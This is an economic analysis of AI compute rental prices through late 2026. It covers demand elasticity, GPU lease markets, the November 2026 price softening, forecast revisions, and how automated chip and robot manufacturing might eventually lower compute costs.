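The forecast that labs would spend less was wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic each roughly tripled their compute spending in 2025. The rental price of H100s on one-year contracts had fallen only slightly by the second quarter, and it had been drifting down before DeepSeek's release. This is good evidence that demand didn't collapse, but we can't tell from it whether ε was above or below 1, because supply and demand were both growing quickly for other reasons.

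### What the 2026 data imply

Tunguz calculates an elasticity of 4.3 from Ramp's data and 6.8 from OpenRouter's. Both figures come from comparing the growth in tokens with the fall in price, which counts every extra token as an effect of the lower price. But many customers would have used more AI in 2026 even if prices had not changed, because agents could do more.

Total spending on AI output is proportional to A · q^(1 − ε), where A is the level of demand at a given price, q is the price and ε is the price elasticity of demand. If ε is exactly 1, spending grows at the same rate as A, whatever happens to the price. Between early January and mid-November 2026, paid token use on OpenRouter grew 44-fold and spending grew 7.6-fold, while the average price fell 83% (EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026)). The elasticity was therefore above 1 only if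 demand would have grown less than 7.6-fold at unchanged prices. It is hard to judge whether it would have, particularly because OpenRouter may have won some of the business from other sellers.

The most recent figures point to a lower elasticity. In the latest four-week comparison, tokens on OpenRouter rose 39% and spending was flat, so the average price must have fallen about 28%. ε was below 1 if demand would have grown at all without the price cut, and about 0.7 if it would have grown 10%. In Ramp's data, spending was also flat in August and September while usage rose, which Kharazian told Phillips had never happened before, and spending grew only 1.65% in October. But a few weeks of flat spending, like the short-run estimates of Demirer and colleagues, may understate the response over a year or two.

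The earlier rise in rents doesn't prove that the elasticity was above 1 either. With ε at 0.5 and chips four times as productive, rents would still have risen 48% if A had outgrown C by a factor of about 2.4. In that case efficiency would have held rents down, since they would have risen almost sixfold without it.

### Will people run out of uses for cheap AI?

Epoch AI gives two reasons to expect efficiency to raise spending on compute. First, a better algorithm makes a large training run more rewarding, since the same budget now produces a stronger model. This raises A in the formula. DeepSeek's main innovations had this effect, because they should work at the largest scales as well as on small budgets. Second, cheaper AI can replace other things companies pay for, above all labour. If AI could do every job, employers might spend as much on compute as they now spend on wages. Wages are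 about 60% of American GDP and computing hardware about 0.6%, so spending could grow a hundredfold even without economic growth.

That hundredfold increase requires AI that can replace workers in general. The historical record is also weaker evidence than it seems, because spending and efficiency can rise together without one causing the other. Labs might have spent even more if each new use had needed more chips.

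As computing costs plunged, spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of American GDP in 2000. The share declined after the dot-com crash, although costs kept falling. Epoch AI attributes this to people running out of uses for more devices, since most people gain little from a second phone. Demand for chatbots could level off in the same way. Someone who asks ten questions a day won't ask forty just because each costs a quarter as much, so a lab that halves the compute per answer may use half as much compute in total.

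Ramp's data offer some support for saturation. About 1% of businesses, mostly in technology, finance and technical services, account for 80% of what Ramp's customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic. These businesses were cutting back fastest over the summer. Engineering teams still accounted for 72% of the spending that Kharazian could assign to a department in October. Their spending had fallen from its summer high even as they used more AI. Customer support's share grew from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian expects customer support work to go to cheap, fast models, which need fewer chips.

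Rents can still rise when one use is saturated, because other users can take the freed chips. Suppose that chatbots occupy half of all chips and their users want no more output at any price, while coding agents occupy the rest. A fourfold efficiency gain frees three quarters of the chatbots' chips. If the coding agents get them all, they have 1.75 times as many chips, each four times as productive, and produce seven times as much. Rents then rise by 51% if the price elasticity of demand for coding is 2, but fall by 43% if it is 1. The break-even elasticity is about 1.4. The more uses are saturated, the more strongly demand in the remaining ones has to respond to lower prices to keep rents from falling. Labs could also give chatbot users a larger model instead of freeing the chips, if those users or advertisers will pay for the better answers.

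## What would make compute prices fall before chip-making is automated?

Compute gets cheaper when supply grows faster than the amount buyers would take at the current price. Demand doesn't have to shrink. Suppose supply grows 2.5-fold in a year, as chip sales have been doing, and the rent of a B200 falls from $7.21 an hour to $3.35, roughly the owner's full cost if the chip is idle a fifth of the time. The elasticity of demand determines how fast demand can grow while that happens:

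| Elasticity of demand for compute | Supply must outgrow demand by a factor of | Growth in demand over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.2 | 2.1-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7-fold |
| 1 | 2.2 | 1.2-fold |

At the lowest elasticity, rents would halve in a year when demand doubled.

### New capacity arriving together

High rents attract many builders at once. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2026 that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs about $50 billion and brings in $40 billion a year. At that rate a project would recover its cost in 15 months, though Cape Fear Advisors point out that only contracts of a few months pay that much. Companies that order in the same months also wait about the same time for chips and power, so their capacity tends to arrive together.

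The forecasts for 2027 don't show an obvious oversupply of chips, though. In June, JPMorgan estimated that AI chip shipments would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 (up 61%) and 23.3 million in 2027 (up 43%), according to a passage from The Information that Parekh quotes. Compute will grow faster than shipments because newer chips are more powerful, but there would still be a surplus in 2027 only if demand grew more slowly.

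Rents on the open market can fall without a general surplus, because so few chips reach it. For most of 2026, nearly all new chips went into contracts of up to five years, and the market for contracts under three years almost stopped, according to SemiAnalysis figures reported by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). SemiAnalysis expects three new sources of short-term supply. An Nvidia programme with smaller clouds, such as Firmus and GMI, will add more than 600 megawatts, mostly on contracts of one to three years. SpaceX is building up to 3 gigawatts. New American export rules have left another 300 megawatts without tenants. Together these are about an eighth of the 30 gigawatts or more that Dylan Patel expected companies to add in 2027, but they are large relative to a short-term market that had hardly any chips to rent.

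SpaceX's existing customers could release more capacity. Once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity it promised, Anthropic will pay it $3.1 billion a month, and from early 2027 the contract can end on 90 days' notice, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). At about $11 per chip-hour, that is enough to rent about 390,000 Blackwell chips, which need more than 0.8 gigawatts of power. Anthropic's executives told analysts in November that the arrangement would not continue past the middle of 2027. Elon Musk replied that Anthropic would very probably stay and wanted to rent much more. Both companies have a financial interest in what they say, since Anthropic has a price to negotiate and SpaceX got nearly a third of its third-quarter revenue from Anthropic.

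### Slower revenue growth and dearer credit

Slower revenue growth at the labs, like that of autumn 2026, eventually lowers their demand for compute, but it can first increase the supply for rent. Most large contracts are take-or-pay, so the renter owes the money whether or not it uses the chips. If a lab has signed for 3 million chips next year but can use only 2 million, it can't cancel the rest, so it offers them to other renters at whatever price they will pay. This adds a million chips to the open market without any new ones being built. The Information found start-ups doing this on a small scale, trying to rent out spare servers.

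More expensive credit is likely to lower compute rents at first and support them later. It hurts labs and start-ups that pay for compute with investors' money, which reduces demand within months. It also raises the cost of owning a chip. On the B200 figures used earlier, the full cost per hour before any idle time is $2.43 with borrowing at 6%, $2.68 at 10% and $2.93 at 14%. Builders who can't afford the higher cost cancel projects, so there is less compute to rent a year or two later.

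Financing had begun to tighten by late 2026. The Information's *Are GPU Loans Safe From Rising Rates?* reports that the Federal Reserve had raised interest rates, with another rise expected soon, while investors were growing more sceptical. Smaller clouds are the most exposed. In *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, a SemiAnalysis report from July, Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026) calculate that raising a cloud's borrowing cost from 5.6% to 10% cuts its pre-tax profit margin from 14.8% to 5.4%. Lenders offer the lower rate only to a cloud that has already signed a contract of about five years to rent its chips to a company with excellent credit, and this caution had kept short contracts rare.

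Nvidia has tried to loosen this constraint by guaranteeing some clouds a minimum price for six years. In an example from Nishball and colleagues, the guarantee on a GB300, an upgraded Blackwell chip, starts at $3.68 an hour. If the cloud rents the chip out at $6.75, it gives Nvidia 40% of the difference, or $1.23, and keeps $5.52. If the cloud finds no customer, Nvidia has to rent the chip from it at the guaranteed price. The guarantee protects the cloud and its lenders, but it doesn't stop market rents from falling below the guaranteed price. It probably lowers market rents, because it allows clouds to build clusters that nobody would otherwise have financed.

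Bankruptcies wouldn't remove much supply either. Lenders usually want a project's cash flow to be 1.3 times its debt payments, so cash flow can fall by 23% before the cloud can't make those payments. A cloud with short contracts could reach that point quickly in a slump. But whoever ends up with the chips will want to earn something from them. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that owners rarely move a server rack once installed, and that the loan agreements of CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale bar them from selling GPU servers in the ordinary course of business.

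### How much of the rent is profit?

Rents can fall a long way without new technology because much of today's rent is profit. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a B200 cost Nvidia about $6,400 to produce, nearly half of it for memory, and sold for $30,000 to $40,000. At $35,000, Nvidia's gross margin is 82%.

Cutting the chip's price changes only part of the owner's cost. At $38 billion per gigawatt, each B200 takes about $81,500 of investment, including its share of the server, network and building. The table keeps those other costs fixed, along with five years of use, 10% interest and a fifth of the hours idle:

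| Nvidia's gross margin | Price of a B200 | Owner's full cost per hour | Below the $7.21 rent by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | $35,000 | $3.35 | 54% |
| 50% | $12,800 | $2.51 | 65% |
| 0% | $6,400 | $2.27 | 69% |

Of the $7.21, about $3.86 is surplus for the chip's owner and $1.08 is Nvidia's profit. The remaining $2.27 pays for everything else, including the profits of TSMC, the memory makers and the builders. Competition among owners could therefore cut rents by more than half even if Nvidia never lowered its prices. Removing all of Nvidia's profit as well would bring the total fall to about 70%. Any further fall would require better chips, better factories or cheaper buildings.

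The estimate is rough. Memory has become much more expensive since 2025, and if that doubled the memory cost of a B200, the last row would rise by about 11 cents. Nishball and colleagues provide a partial check. In their example, the guaranteed price for a GB300 averages $2.36 an hour over six years, and a cloud provider that received only that price would cover its debts but earn a return of about zero. In a deep glut, rents could temporarily fall below all of these figures, towards the running cost of about 22 cents.

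Nvidia has little reason to cut prices while its customers earn large surpluses, so rental prices probably have to fall first. Pressure would come soonest from buyers on long contracts, whose surplus is thin. In July, a GB300 on a six-year contract rented for about $4 an hour. A fall of 30% to 40% would bring that down to between $2.40 and $2.80, barely above the guaranteed price. Analysts have mostly considered much smaller changes. The bank Mizuho studied cuts of 4% to 13% in Nvidia's prices, according to *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news agency 财联社. A 13% cut on a $35,000 chip would lower the owner's cost by about 17 cents an hour.

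Rival chips lower compute prices mainly by reducing these margins. Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and AMD's GPUs mostly need the same wafers, memory and packaging as Nvidia's, so while those are scarce, making more of one chip means making fewer of another. Rivals add to total supply only if they get more computation from each wafer or use factories that Nvidia doesn't. But they do limit what Nvidia can charge. Cape Fear Advisors argue that no renter will pay more for an hour of compute than it would spend to produce that hour itself. That limit may be quite low for Google and Amazon because they have their own chips, which a start-up doesn't.

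### Rules and pauses

A government can lower the price of renting chips by barring some customers. China could not freely import the best American chips, but Chinese companies had been renting them in other countries, especially in Southeast Asia. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department's export-control office (BIS, 2026) released a rule on remote access to AI chips. It took effect on 19 November, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Exporters now need a licence to supply chips to any data centre that they know provides "significant" compute to companies based in China and certain other countries.

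The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a score that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s or 330 B200s. Data centres already above it have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the United States. That will probably divert some new chips to American data centres.

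The 300 megawatts that SemiAnalysis links to the rule would power about 140,000 B200s. On the projection used earlier, that is around 0.6% of the chips that will exist at the end of 2026. They would lower rents by only 2% or 3%, even at an elasticity of 0.25. The effect could be larger because these chips are all being offered for rent at once in a thin market.

Labs could also cut demand by pausing training. OpenAI and Anthropic had about a fifth of the world's compute at the end of 2025. If half of that went to training and research, and both labs stopped that work and sublet the chips, demand would fall by about 10%. Rents would fall by 19% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 34% at 0.25. Rents would fall much less if the labs used the chips to serve customers. A short pause would have little lasting effect, since the labs would want the chips back. A long pause could have a larger effect,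 because demand for compute has grown largely through better models.

Rules that restrict building data centres have the opposite effect. *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026) reports SemiAnalysis's estimate that the outcome of the American midterm elections delayed 5.8 gigawatts of data centres due in late 2027 and early 2028. That is nearly twenty times the capacity that the export rule seems to have released.

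### The softening of November 2026

Several of these forces acted at once in November. On the 24th, SemiAnalysis told clients that "we are starting to see signs of a broader pricing cooldown" (quoted by Parekh from The Information). The main example was SpaceX, which had cut its rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. The new price matched the rate for large customers such as Anthropic and Google (SpaceX资讯, 2026, *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*), so small customers were no longer paying extra just to get chips.

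The same note reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX was already offering to lease them to others starting in early 2027 for about $5 an hour, 23% less than the H200 price on Ornn's market.

A larger figure followed within a week, when The Information reported that multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had become 30% to 40% cheaper in a few weeks, according to 财联社's account of the report. Cheah, who had described the 2024 price collapse, said his company, Featherless AI, had just rented B200s and B300s for three to five years at 20% below October's average. SemiAnalysis then reported that contract prices for B300s and GB300s fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most of those contracts.

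| What changed | Size of the change | First source |
|---|---|---|
| Small Blackwell clusters at SpaceX | From $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12 | SemiAnalysis; Musk confirmed the cut |
| 50,000 H200s that Anthropic rents | No renewal; on offer at about $5 | SemiAnalysis |
| Multi-year contracts for some advanced Nvidia chips | Down 30–40% in a few weeks | The Information |
| Three- to five-year leases on B200s and B300s | 20% below October's average | Cheah, a renter |
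| B300 and GB300 contracts | Down 10% in November | SemiAnalysis |
| B300s on Ornn's market | Down 24% from mid-October | Ornn |
| H200s on Ornn's market | Down 16% from 11 November | Ornn |
| B200s on Ornn's market | Down 9% from 8 November | Ornn |
| Large, tightly linked clusters | Up, by an unstated amount | Musk |

The long list of headlines comes from only a few sources, with three of the rows from SemiAnalysis. The percentages also describe different things. A fall of 30% to 40% in "some" multi-year contracts is compatible with an average fall of 10%, especially if the first figure comes from the sellers most anxious to find customers.

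Musk argued that there are now two markets. He wrote on 28 November that rents were falling for groups of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer, while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). The distinction makes sense, because only large clusters with fast networks are suitable for training big models. But SpaceX rents out large clusters and was looking for other people's GB300s to run its Grok models, so it would gain if others believed both parts of the claim. Its offer of 50,000 H200s at a discount also doesn't fit the claim well, though those chips are old and the price is for 2027.

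SemiAnalysis argues that demand hasn't weakened. According to 华尔街见闻, it says short-term prices had been distorted because hardly any chips were traded, and the November figure is the price at which buyers and sellers could finally trade in volume. Buyers could now reserve 20,000 GB300s from February 2027 and bargain over the price. The rise in volume supports SemiAnalysis's view, because the quantity traded should rise when extra supply lowers a price and fall when weaker demand does. Still, OpenAI's flat revenue and the start-ups with spare servers suggest that some demand had weakened too. SemiAnalysis itself had just lowered its forecasts for chip spending because labs' revenue was growing more slowly.

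The fall was also small compared with the rise before it. At the start of December, a B200 cost $8.92 an hour on Ornn's market, about 10% below its peak but 40% above its price in early September. On Silicon Data's index, the B200's price was still rising in late November.

### What do contract prices imply about the future?

A forward curve turns the prices of today's contracts into rents for future periods. Suppose a one-year contract costs $7 an hour and a two-year contract $6. The two-year renter pays an average of $6, so if the first year is worth $7, the second must be worth $5. More generally, if a contract of T years costs p and a longer one of U years costs q, and interest is ignored, the implied rent for the time between them is

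(U · q − T · p) / (U − T)

Silicon Data began selling such a curve for the A100, H100 and B200 in April 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Data brings transparency to future GPU prices for enterprise CFOs* (2026). The curve gives today's prices for reserving a chip for a given term, and the on-demand rents those prices imply for later dates.

In July, a one-year GB300 contract cost $6.75 an hour and a six-year contract about $4, according to Nishball and colleagues. The formula gives an average of $3.45 an hour for the last five years, about half the first-year price.

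The expected rent was probably somewhat higher than the implied rent of $3.45, because an owner who signs for six years accepts a lower price in return for protection against a slump. Nishball and colleagues expect a cloud that rents year by year to earn slightly more on average, as compensation for taking that risk.

The curve has predicted rents poorly so far. In November 2025, it implied that a B200 would rent for $3.91 in November 2026, but the index then stood at $7.21, 84% higher. Owners' caution can't explain a gap that large. Traders, like most analysts, had expected rents to keep falling.

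By late November 2026, a 24-month B200 contract cost roughly $6 an hour, about 17% less than renting on demand. If the on-demand price falls in a straight line and averages $6 over the contract, it would drop by a third, to about $4.75, by the end of 2028. That would still be well above the owner's full cost of $3.35 an hour. Contract prices therefore imply that the shortage will ease slowly.

Futures would make such expectations easier to observe. A compute futures contract pays out according to a rental index on a set date, so nobody has to deliver chips. Suppose a cloud provider sells futures at $6 an hour and the index then falls to $4. It loses $2 an hour in rent and gains $2 an hour on the futures. A start-up worried about rising rents could buy the futures instead. CME, the Chicago exchange group, planned to list futures on H100 and B200 rents from 5 October 2026 (Dina 2026, *Nvidia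 GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*), but then delayed them. Until such futures trade heavily, the curve will be based on private contracts that few people can see.

### SemiAnalysis cuts its forecast

On 13 November, SemiAnalysis sharply lowered its forecast of world spending on AI chips, only 11 days after the previous version. 456X Semi-AI gives the new figures for 2027 and 2029 and the growth rates and cuts from which the others follow:

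| Year | Earlier forecast ($ billion) | November forecast ($ billion) | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 770 | 627 | 19% |
| 2028 | 1,060 | 759 | 28% |
| 2029 | 1,350 | 796 | 41% |
| 2030 | 1,540 | 923 | 40% |

SemiAnalysis gave the most weight to two causes, slower revenue growth at the frontier labs and more cautious investors, and ranked the delays after the midterm elections third. It remained more optimistic than most about the labs' revenue, but reasoned that the average investor's expectations limit how much money builders can raise.

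SemiAnalysis's cut to its spending forecast mostly reflects lower prices. The new forecast for 2030 has 40% less spending than the earlier version but only 15% less silicon area in the chips, so spending per unit of silicon is 29% lower. In 2028, silicon area grows 80% while spending grows 21%, so spending per unit of silicon falls by a third. It falls by another third in 2029. If designers also increase the computation from each unit of silicon by 40% a year, the purchase price of computation would halve each year, compared with a fall of about a third a year since 2023.

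Part of that comes from a changing mix of chips. SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of Nvidia's 2030 data-centre compute revenue by 66%, far more than it cut its forecast of total spending, and left its forecast for Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs, largely unchanged. As cheaper chips take a larger share, the average price falls even if no company lowers its own prices. Either way, SemiAnalysis expects chipmakers to lose much of their scarcity rent before 2030, without a breakthrough in manufacturing. Its forecasts have changed quickly, though. In July, Nishball and colleagues expected AI investment of well over $2 trillion in 2028, including buildings and power.

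### Memory-chip cycles

The memory industry has repeatedly gone from shortage to glut. When prices rise, each maker can profit by building a factory, and because they all see the same prices, they tend to build at the same time. The factories open about two years later. By then customers have often stockpiled chips for fear of running out, so orders drop just as supply rises. Because a finished factory costs nearly as much idle as running, its owner keeps it running until prices fall close to the cost of materials and labour.

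Prices of DRAM, the main type of memory, more than doubled between mid-2016 and the autumn of 2018, then fell by more than half by the end of 2019. Another upturn began with the pandemic and ended in 2022. Micron's revenue fell from $30.8 billion in its 2022 financial year to $15.5 billion the next, and its gross margin turned negative. Shortages in these cycles lasted about two years, and slumps lasted one to two years.

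If the compute shortage that began in late 2025 lasted as long as the DRAM shortage of 2016 to 2018, it would end around the start of 2028. But two or three cycles in another industry are weak evidence, and the H100 shortage of 2023 ended within about a year.

A compute glut would also develop differently from a memory glut. Memory makers and their customers can store unsold chips, which delays the fall in prices and then prolongs it. AI chips mostly go straight into use. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that TSMC's finished goods amount to about two and a half days of shipments, and Nvidia's inventory to a third of a quarter's shipments. Owners of surplus compute would have idle hours they can't store, so on-demand rents could fall faster than memory prices do. Most renters would notice the fall slowly because they have multi-year contracts, while memory buyers have often renegotiated every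 quarter.

Overbuilding is also less likely at the start of the supply chain. Three large memory makers compete to expand, but TSMC has little competition in leading AI chips and has been careful not to build more capacity than it expects to sell. Too many data centres and too much debt are a greater danger than too many chip factories. Demand for AI chips is also harder to predict, because a new model can make old chips more valuable, as happened in 2026, while nothing similar raises the value of old memory.

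A glut of memory would lower the price of compute mainly by letting Nvidia and its rivals make more chips. The direct saving would be small, because even if the roughly $3,000 of memory in each B200 cost half as much, the chip's owner would save only about 6 cents an hour.

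## When could automated chip manufacturing make compute cheap?

Automation could make compute cheap if it let companies build chip factories, and the tools inside them, several times faster than they do now. AI and robots would have to design the chips, make them, and build the factories and tools. If they became able to do all of this in 2030, automation might start to lower compute rental prices in the late 2030s. Renting the computation an H100 does in an hour could eventually cost roughly 10 to 20 cents, compared with about $3 now.

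### Four kinds of work to automate

Chipmakers have gone furthest in automating the running of their factories, which is also where more automation would save the least.

| Work | Automation by late 2026 | What more automation would improve | Delay before output changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing chips | Software does much of the layout, and AI writes code that engineers check | Computation per wafer | Months |
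| Improving manufacturing processes | AI can help analyse results, but experiments need real wafers and machines | Computation per wafer, and the share of chips that work | Many months to several years |
| Running factories | Machines carry and process the wafers, while people maintain and supervise the machines | Labour costs, which are small | Months |
| Building factories and their tools | People do most of the work | The number of wafers | Years |

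Design is the easiest part to automate because engineers do it on computers and can test much of it in simulation. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, points out that a factory can start printing a new design within weeks. Printing as many chips as already exist would take about a year. The gain may be modest, though. AI 2027 forecast that leading labs would automate the design of specialised chips in 2027, and that the average chip made that year would do 2.4 times as much computation per unit of area as an H100, compared with 2.2 times without automated design. The improvement is only 9%, partly because labs in the forecast use most of their automated researchers for other things.

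Better manufacturing processes have historically mattered more. A speaker at a National Academies symposium about two decades ago estimated that the unit cost of chips falls by around 30% each time output doubles, compared with 10% to 15% for military aircraft. The savings came mainly from fitting more chips on each wafer and from a growing share of chips that worked, not necessarily from more productive workers. AI could speed up this kind of learning, but a wafer typically takes months to go through a leading factory, and an AI researcher has to wait as long as a person does. AI could run more experiments at once, but they would take up machines that would otherwise be making chips for sale.

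Robots are a long way from building a chip factory. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Customers bought most of them for research or marketing, because the robots can't yet do much useful work. Production of robotic arms is higher, at about 570,000 a year, but has been doubling only every eight years. Robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes (Binder, 2026, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*), but installing an EUV machine is much harder.

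### A factory without workers

Replacing the people who run a chip factory would hardly change the price of compute. Suppose a factory costs $20 billion and employs 3,000 people at $100,000 a year each. If the owner writes off the factory over five years, it costs $4 billion a year and the staff cost $300 million, or 7% of the combined cost. Including materials and power would make the staff's share even smaller.

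If free robots cut the $6,400 cost of producing a B200 by 7%, they would save about $450 per chip. Spread over five years of rentals, with interest, the saving is less than 2 cents an hour on a chip that rents for $7.21 an hour. Robots also wouldn't add shifts, because leading chip factories already run day and night. They could raise output by fixing machines sooner or spoiling fewer wafers, but only up to the machines' capacity.

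New factories could lower the price of compute much further even if each chip cost as much to make as before, because most of today's rental price is profit that competition would remove.

### How AI could speed up its own chip supply

Davidson and colleagues describe two feedback loops that involve chips. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research now done by people at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. The better chips run more and better AI systems, which design still better chips. This loop needs no new factories. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials and build and run the factories, and the additional chips run AI that designs better robots.

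A loop speeds up, with each doubling of output coming sooner than the last, if doubling the input more than doubles the output. In the chip technology loop, the input is research and the output is computation per dollar. Historically, doubling all the inputs to hardware research has yielded about five doublings of computation per dollar. Davidson and colleagues expect fewer doublings from AI, because those inputs included equipment and experiments as well as thinking, and because chips are getting closer to physical limits.

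For chip production, doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, so the ratio starts at about one. Any improvement in the robots' design raises the ratio, unless scarce materials limit it.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it speeds up on its own | Room for growth before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip technology | Months to bring new technology into factories, and many months to print the chips | 65% | About a millionfold |
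| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | About 100,000-fold on Earth |

These odds are rough and leave out regulation and war. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) set out the analysis behind the odds in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, which they call a rough research note. The odds apply only once AI does all the work in the loop, and they don't include an estimate of when that will happen.

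Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first, then work on chip technology, and chip production last. Training a new model takes about three months, while building a chip factory takes years. Better models could therefore make existing chips more valuable well before robots build new ones, so automation may raise chip rents before it lowers them.

### How quickly could robots and factories double?

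In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate that a fully automated economy would take about a year to double its robots and other machinery. They reach this estimate in two ways, assuming today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to control it.

American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that output were new buildings and equipment, they could replace their entire stock in about two years. This estimate ignores what the new machines would produce. If new machines start work immediately, the stock doubles in 1.4 years, or 1.8 years if a tenth of it wears out annually. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could shorten the two-year estimate by a factor of two to four, to one year or less.

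The other calculation estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and gets twice as much done per hour would do $240,000 of work a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months. But that cost assumes the robot factory already exists. A manufacturer normally spreads the cost of a factory over about ten years. If the number of robots has to double in one year, so does the number of factories, and the factory cost per robot is ten times as high. For this reason, Davidson and Hadshar raise the estimate to one or two years, then lower it to about one year because AI would replace the paid engineers. Their appendix gives a more cautious final estimate of "a few years".

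Binder gets a similar answer from more detailed data, the US government's 2017 tables of what 402 industries buy from one another and what equipment they hold. Binder calculates the fastest possible growth if robots did all the work and the economy reinvested everything it made. Output would double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. If people consumed half of the output, it would double every 20 months. Robots and chips are such a small part of the total that making them ten times as expensive would hardly slow growth.

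Chip factories may be harder to copy than the average factory. Denain and Rivière note that the precision gears in robots need micrometre tolerances and no cleanrooms, while chipmakers work in nanometres. But chipmaking is a small part of the economy, so it could at first grow faster than the economy as a whole by taking builders and machinery from other industries. American tank production grew about 4.5-fold a year in the Second World War with human workers. However, carmakers could convert their factories to make tanks, and no other industry's factories could easily switch to making EUV machines.

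Money is a smaller obstacle. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* points out that Nvidia's earnings in 2025 alone could cover TSMC's entire investment over the previous three years. There is also demand for faster construction. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants a factory that can produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week, or 52 gigawatts a year. That would be 2.6 times what companies were expected to add in 2026.

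### When would supply overtake demand?

Suppose the demand for compute at a given price triples every year and its price elasticity is 1. The price of compute is then multiplied each year by 3/g, where g is the factor by which capacity grows that year.

| Time for capacity to double | Growth in capacity per year | Change in price per year |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4-fold | +112% |
| 12 months | 2-fold | +50% |
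| 7.6 months | 3-fold | None |
| 6 months | 4-fold | −25% |
| 3 months | 16-fold | −81% |

On these assumptions, the price of compute would rise by 50% a year even if an automated industry doubled its capacity every year. If the number of chips doubled each year and each new chip also did 1.35 times as much computation as the previous year's chips, capacity would grow 2.7-fold and the price would still rise by 11% annually.

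The industry would probably speed up, though, because companies get better at making things as they make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar used the rate at which costs have fallen in industries such as chemicals, energy and computer hardware to estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. The next table takes three doublings as the middle case and starts when the first robot-built chip factories open.

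| Years since the first factories opened | Time for capacity to double until then | Price of an H100-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $3.08 |
| 3 | 12 months | $10.40 |
| 4.5 | 6 months | $6.75 |
| 5.25 | 3 months | $1.92 |

The price more than triples, then falls below its starting point about five years after the factories open. Real growth wouldn't come in such neat steps, and the starting price could be very different by then. The last row is especially doubtful, since companies would have to build factories, power plants and data centres in a few months.

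Demand might not triple every year for so long either. If demand only doubled each year, doubling supply each year would hold the price steady. But a boom in robots would create demand for compute, because robots need AI to control them. Binder also expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. New chip factories could therefore become more expensive just when chipmakers wanted to build the most.

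### Waiting for the first factories

ASML's suppliers would probably need a year or two to build new workshops before ASML could make many more EUV machines. Delivery usually takes another 12 to 18 months, and installation and tuning add some months more. The whole sequence might therefore take three to four years if chipmakers put up the factory buildings in the meantime. If supply grew 1.7-fold and demand tripled each year, the price of compute would rise 76% a year during the wait.

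*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, treats haste as an extra cost. It cites an estimate of 1.6 to 2.2 years for a chip factory to go from construction to production, and assumes that costs rise steeply when companies expand faster. Compared with slow expansion, each unit of new compute costs more by a factor of

((1 + a · x)^χ − 1) / (χ · a · x)

Here x is the compute added in a year divided by the existing stock, a measures how tight the bottlenecks are, and χ sets how steeply costs rise. GATE considers values of χ above 2. With a = 1 and χ = 3, adding as much compute as already exists makes each unit 2.3 times as expensive, and adding three times as much makes it 7 times as expensive. GATE also assumes that 30% of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year, so to quadruple the stock in a year, companies must add 3.3 times the original amount, at nearly 8 times the usual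 cost per unit.

These values of a and χ are only illustrations, but they show that rapid growth in supply doesn't guarantee low prices. To lower prices, full-stack automation would have to ease the bottlenecks, which in GATE means a lower a or χ. Users choose those values, so they can use the model to work out what an assumption about how quickly supply responds would imply, but not to estimate how quickly it will respond.

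The slow part is getting robots that can do the work, and making enough of them is unlikely to add much delay. Denain and Rivière calculate that if current trends continued, manufacturers would be making about 200,000 humanoids a year by the end of 2027, enough to build 20 chip factories at once if each took 10,000 robots. New robot factories take six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. If demand surged from the end of 2027, output could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, even with people running the robot factories.

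### How low could the price go?

The lower limit on the price is the cost of energy, materials and tools. Energy is the easiest to estimate. AI 2027 estimates that a data centre needed 1.3 kilowatts for each H100 in 2023, including cooling. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about 10 cents an hour, or 3% of the current rent.

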